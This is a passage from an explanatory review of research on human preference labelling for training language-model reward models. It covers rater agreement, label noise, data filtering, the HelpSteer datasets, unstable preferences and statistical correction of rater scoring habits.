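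Later work partly confirms these findings. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed a fault that clinicians recognised, and still found the responses helpful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) offers more reassuring evidence, based on written reasons from trained raters. A language model classified 61.4% of the reasons as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers credit their guidance for keeping raters focused on substance. However, a rater who believes a claim because it sounds authoritative will write that the response is accurate, so written reasons can't rule out the effect that Hosking and colleagues found.

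### How much noise harms a model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of noise directly. They needed to know the right answer to every pair, so they treated one large reward model's choices as correct by definition. They then corrupted a chosen share of those choices, trained a smaller language model on the result, and used the same reward model to judge how often its responses beat those it gave before this training.

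The win rate fell slowly at first as label noise increased, then steeply. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model slightly worse. Random errors, errors that were more common on close pairs, and errors from a flawed reward model all did similar harm at equal rates.

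This experiment isolates the effect of noise well, because only the labels change while the prompts, responses and model stay the same. It supports the third premise but suggests a modest benefit for typical projects. If raters err independently, raising agreement from 72% to 80% reduces noise by about six points, in a range where noise has a gentle effect on the win rate, so the win rate should rise by less than six points. Using three uncalibrated raters per pair would reduce noise more, since their majority vote would be wrong on only about 7.5% of pairs, but it would triple the labelling cost. The models in the experiment were small, with 770 million parameters, and the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

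Gao and colleagues tested label errors that did not consistently favour any trait a model could learn to pursue. They did not test a bias that all raters share. When raters consistently favour confident text, training rewards confidence, and the model learns this bias more reliably as labels are added.

Independent errors and shared bias also affect evaluations differently. Suppose model X gives the better response on 60% of prompts. Independent errors on 17% of labels reduce its measured win rate to about 57%, and errors on 11% reduce it to about 58%. X still wins in both cases, but calibrated raters, with the 11% error rate, need about a quarter fewer comparisons to establish it. If raters share a preference for confident text and model Y sounds more confident, Y can win no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

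### Training on the pairs that raters agree on

A developer can keep only the pairs on which raters already agree, instead of making them agree. Gao and colleagues tried a related filter that dropped pairs whose two responses had similar rewards. The filter helped when errors were concentrated on these close pairs, even though the best-performing settings discarded more than half of the data. Very strict filtering did harm because too little data remained. The filter didn't help against random errors, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. It also used the reward model that defined the right answers, and no real project has such a model.

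A test with human votes was less favourable. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues had people compare video clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers then trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the least. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the task's own scoring rule.

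| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task, so agreement was somewhat informative. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than a random selection on two tasks, and their lead on the third was within the normal variation between runs.

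Every row draws on the same people, clips and number of labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of selecting by agreement fairly well. It doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because selecting pairs that people agree on means selecting easy pairs, while calibration changes how people judge hard ones. A majority of 50 votes also leaves much less random error to remove than the one to five labels per pair usual in preference annotation. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the top 100 and bottom 100 had 27 pairs in common.

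Another result from the study goes against the third premise itself. The researchers trained figures on labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher score under the task's own rule. Human labels matched the program's on only 58 to 75% of the first pairs. Yet after one round of feedback, the figures trained on human labels did better on all three tasks, for example 0.87 against 0.69 for walking.

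Metcalf and colleagues think the reason is that people could call a tie. The program picked a winner even between two clips of almost random flailing, so the reward model was trained to score clips differently when they hardly differed. When raters disagree about a pair of chatbot responses, that too may be a sign that neither is much better, and a project loses this information if it discards such pairs or forces raters to agree on them.

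The advantage of human labels had disappeared by the final round. Kappa among the participants had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45, but the figures trained on their labels scored 0.61 for standing, against 0.96 for those trained on the program's labels. The clips had changed as the figures improved, so the rise in agreement didn't cause the decline. But the result shows that agreement can rise while labels become less useful relative to an available alternative.

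### What NVIDIA's datasets show

NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects tried to improve preference data by training raters and filtering annotations. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. One rater then scored each response in the dataset. For *HelpSteer2*, the team used at least three raters per response and added two more if the first three disagreed strongly. The team also clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as whether a response's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. It removed raters who consistently disagreed with others and had people review every annotation at least twice. The final dataset left out about half of all annotations.

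The team trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, as a reward model on four datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers. The version trained on *HelpSteer2* scored 88.8%, compared with 66.1% for *HelpSteer*, 73.9% for Anthropic's 2022 data and 79.1% for Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers. But the datasets differ in many ways besides agreement. *HelpSteer2* also had newer prompts and responses from stronger models, and its raters scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, which the team thinks made the scores more comparable. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the clarified guidelines contributed.

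*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains a much cleaner comparison. Its raters also chose between the two responses on a six-point scale, and weighted kappa among the raw choices was 0.489. Keeping the three closest choices and dropping widely split pairs, as in the team's other datasets, raised it to 0.843. The team then removed the 22% of pairs with no clear winner, which brought kappa to 0.878. To test the value of this filtering, it trained the same model with the same method on less filtered versions:

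| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Fully filtered | 93.7 |
| Including pairs with wide disagreement | 92.7 |
| Also using all annotations, not just the closest three | 92.3 |

This comparison changes only the filtering and keeps the prompts, responses, raters and model the same. Of the comparisons on chatbot data discussed here, it comes closest to isolating the effect of agreement. It suggests that higher agreement helps a little, even with fewer training pairs.

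There is reason for some caution about the 1.4-point gain. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score near 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the team used the same benchmark to pick each version's best checkpoint. RewardBench also has one right answer per pair, so a model that has never seen contested pairs loses little on it but may do worse with users who disagree. The result also supports filtering more directly than it supports calibration, because discarding a rater's dissenting choice is different from persuading that rater to judge differently.

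For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues raised the entry requirements. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming, and fluency for other languages. The team trained a separate reward model on each part of the data and tested it on two benchmarks that, for the most part, reward correctness:

| Training data | Kappa after filtering | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
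|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| General | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Other languages | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

On RM-Bench, the parts rank in exactly the reverse order of their agreement, with the lowest-agreement part producing the best reward model, but on JudgeBench the part with the highest agreement did best. The top three kappas are almost identical, and the parts differ in subject, language, size and prompts. A separate vendor also handled the multilingual work. The table therefore can't show that higher agreement does harm, but agreement was a poor guide to which data would score best.

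Raters can agree closely on a standard that differs from the benchmark's, as they did with the programming data. Their guidelines covered whether code had enough comments and followed good style, as well as whether it worked. Agreement was high after filtering, but the reward model trained on their choices scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, where only correctness counts. A developer who wanted readable code might still prefer this model.

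Length is a clearer example of a reward model learning the wrong feature. In RM-Bench tests where the wrong response gets longer while the correct one stays short, the accuracy of a model trained on the three English parts fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. A model trained on the other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. High agreement among the English raters did not prevent a reward model from learning to favour long answers. Yet when the team used both models to train a chatbot, the English one gave better results on three benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge, so which reward model is better depends on the test.

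### When there is no preference to record

The argument for calibration assumes that a right label exists and that raters sometimes miss it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses reflect no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers. Some of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a judgment on the spot and may form a different one next time.

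In one study, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be. One person rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on the 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers drop or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, and redesign questions that lead people to improvise. When a preference is real, they recommend using it and preserving differences between people.

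Calibration may sometimes create the preference it seems to measure. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A rule to prefer the shorter greeting would make this rater perfectly consistent and bring everyone else into agreement. The labels would look like excellent data but record only the rule. The rater would also pass every repeat check that might have revealed the problem.

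The best reply is that a prescriptive project doesn't need raters to have a preference. A rater can apply a rule about greetings without caring about it, just as an examiner can mark an essay correctly without caring about it. The label is right if it follows the rule, so calibration gives raters a standard they lacked, which is what the developer paid for. A judgment formed on the spot can also be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use.

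The reply works for projects that apply the designers' standard, but the developer can then no longer present the labels as evidence of what people want. It fails for descriptive projects, where it is better to allow ties or leave such items out. The number of items affected is uncertain. The evidence comes from scores on a 100-point scale, which are probably less stable than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether removing unstable answers would improve a reward model.

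### Correcting raters statistically

A developer can also leave raters as they are and adjust for their differences afterwards. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for raters who use a scoring scale differently. Suppose one person scores the long bread answer 90 and the short one 80, and another scores them 50 and 40. They have the same preference, but the second is a harsher scorer. The method estimates such habits for each rater in five steps:

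1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences, so that each response has a reward r.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line from rewards to scores: score = α × r + β. The offset β shows how generous the rater is, and the slope α shows how much the rater's scores change when the reward changes.
3. Estimate the sampling variance V of each rater's α and β. It is large for raters with few scores.
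4. Estimate τ², the variance of the true values across raters. This is the variance of the fitted values minus the average V, or zero if the result is negative.
5. Move each rater's values towards the average for all raters.

The last step is called shrinkage. For the slope, it is

α(adjusted) = ω × α(rater) + (1 − ω) × α(average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

and the offset works in the same way. Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single scores vary by 20 points around a rater's line. A rater with four scores has V = 400/4 = 100, so ω is 0.5. If this rater seems 20 points more generous than average, the method assumes that half of that is luck and corrects for 10 points. With 16 scores, ω is 0.8 and the correction is 16 points.

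Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people from 75 countries had with chatbots and scored from 0 to 100. The task was to predict held-out scores for 1,394 raters.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from learning which raters are generous and which are harsh. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters, even though the average error fell. The method needs about five scores per rater to be useful, and with three it did worse than fitting a single line to all raters. It pulls its estimates for raters with few scores most strongly towards the average. If those raters come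 mostly from groups that the data under-represent, the method will understate how much they differ from the majority.

As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change which response a rater is predicted to prefer, because a higher reward always means a higher predicted score. Accuracy in picking the preferred response therefore stayed at 68.34%. If a third rater scores the bread answers 60 and 70, preferring the short one, the method can learn that this rater is moderately generous, but it will still predict the same preference as for everyone else.

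The method therefore has little to offer when raters simply choose between two responses. In the difference between two predicted scores, the offset cancels out:

(α × r(A) + β) − (α × r(B) + β) = α × (r(A) − r(B))

Only the slope remains, and it contributed little on PRISM. The method reduced error by only 0.47% on the MultiPref comparisons, compared with the roughly 18% Raj's formula had predicted. Raj attributes the failure to ordinal preferences that violate the method's assumptions.

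In an extension, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from unseen raters rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if the new labels only record which response has the higher reward, the uncorrected rewards would have produced nearly the same labels. In that case, the gain may come more from replacing noisy human choices with a reward model's predictions than from correcting for each rater.

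Calibration and statistical correction thus repair different faults. Correction suits raters who score harshly or generously. A linear adjustment after scoring takes little work and makes it unnecessary to train everyone to score equally generously, and the original scores remain available if the developer changes the method. But the adjustment can't fix a rater's misreading of a rule, such as the rule that a harmful error outweighs clarity. If half of the raters have misread that rule, the average will be somewhere between the two readings, and only a clearer guideline or a gold item can settle which reading is right.

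Neither shrinkage nor a pilot round helps when all raters make the same mistake and the developer has no evidence besides their labels. If every rater believes a confidently worded but mistaken tip to use hot water, shrinkage moves each rater towards a wrong average, and the raters in a pilot have no disagreement to discuss.
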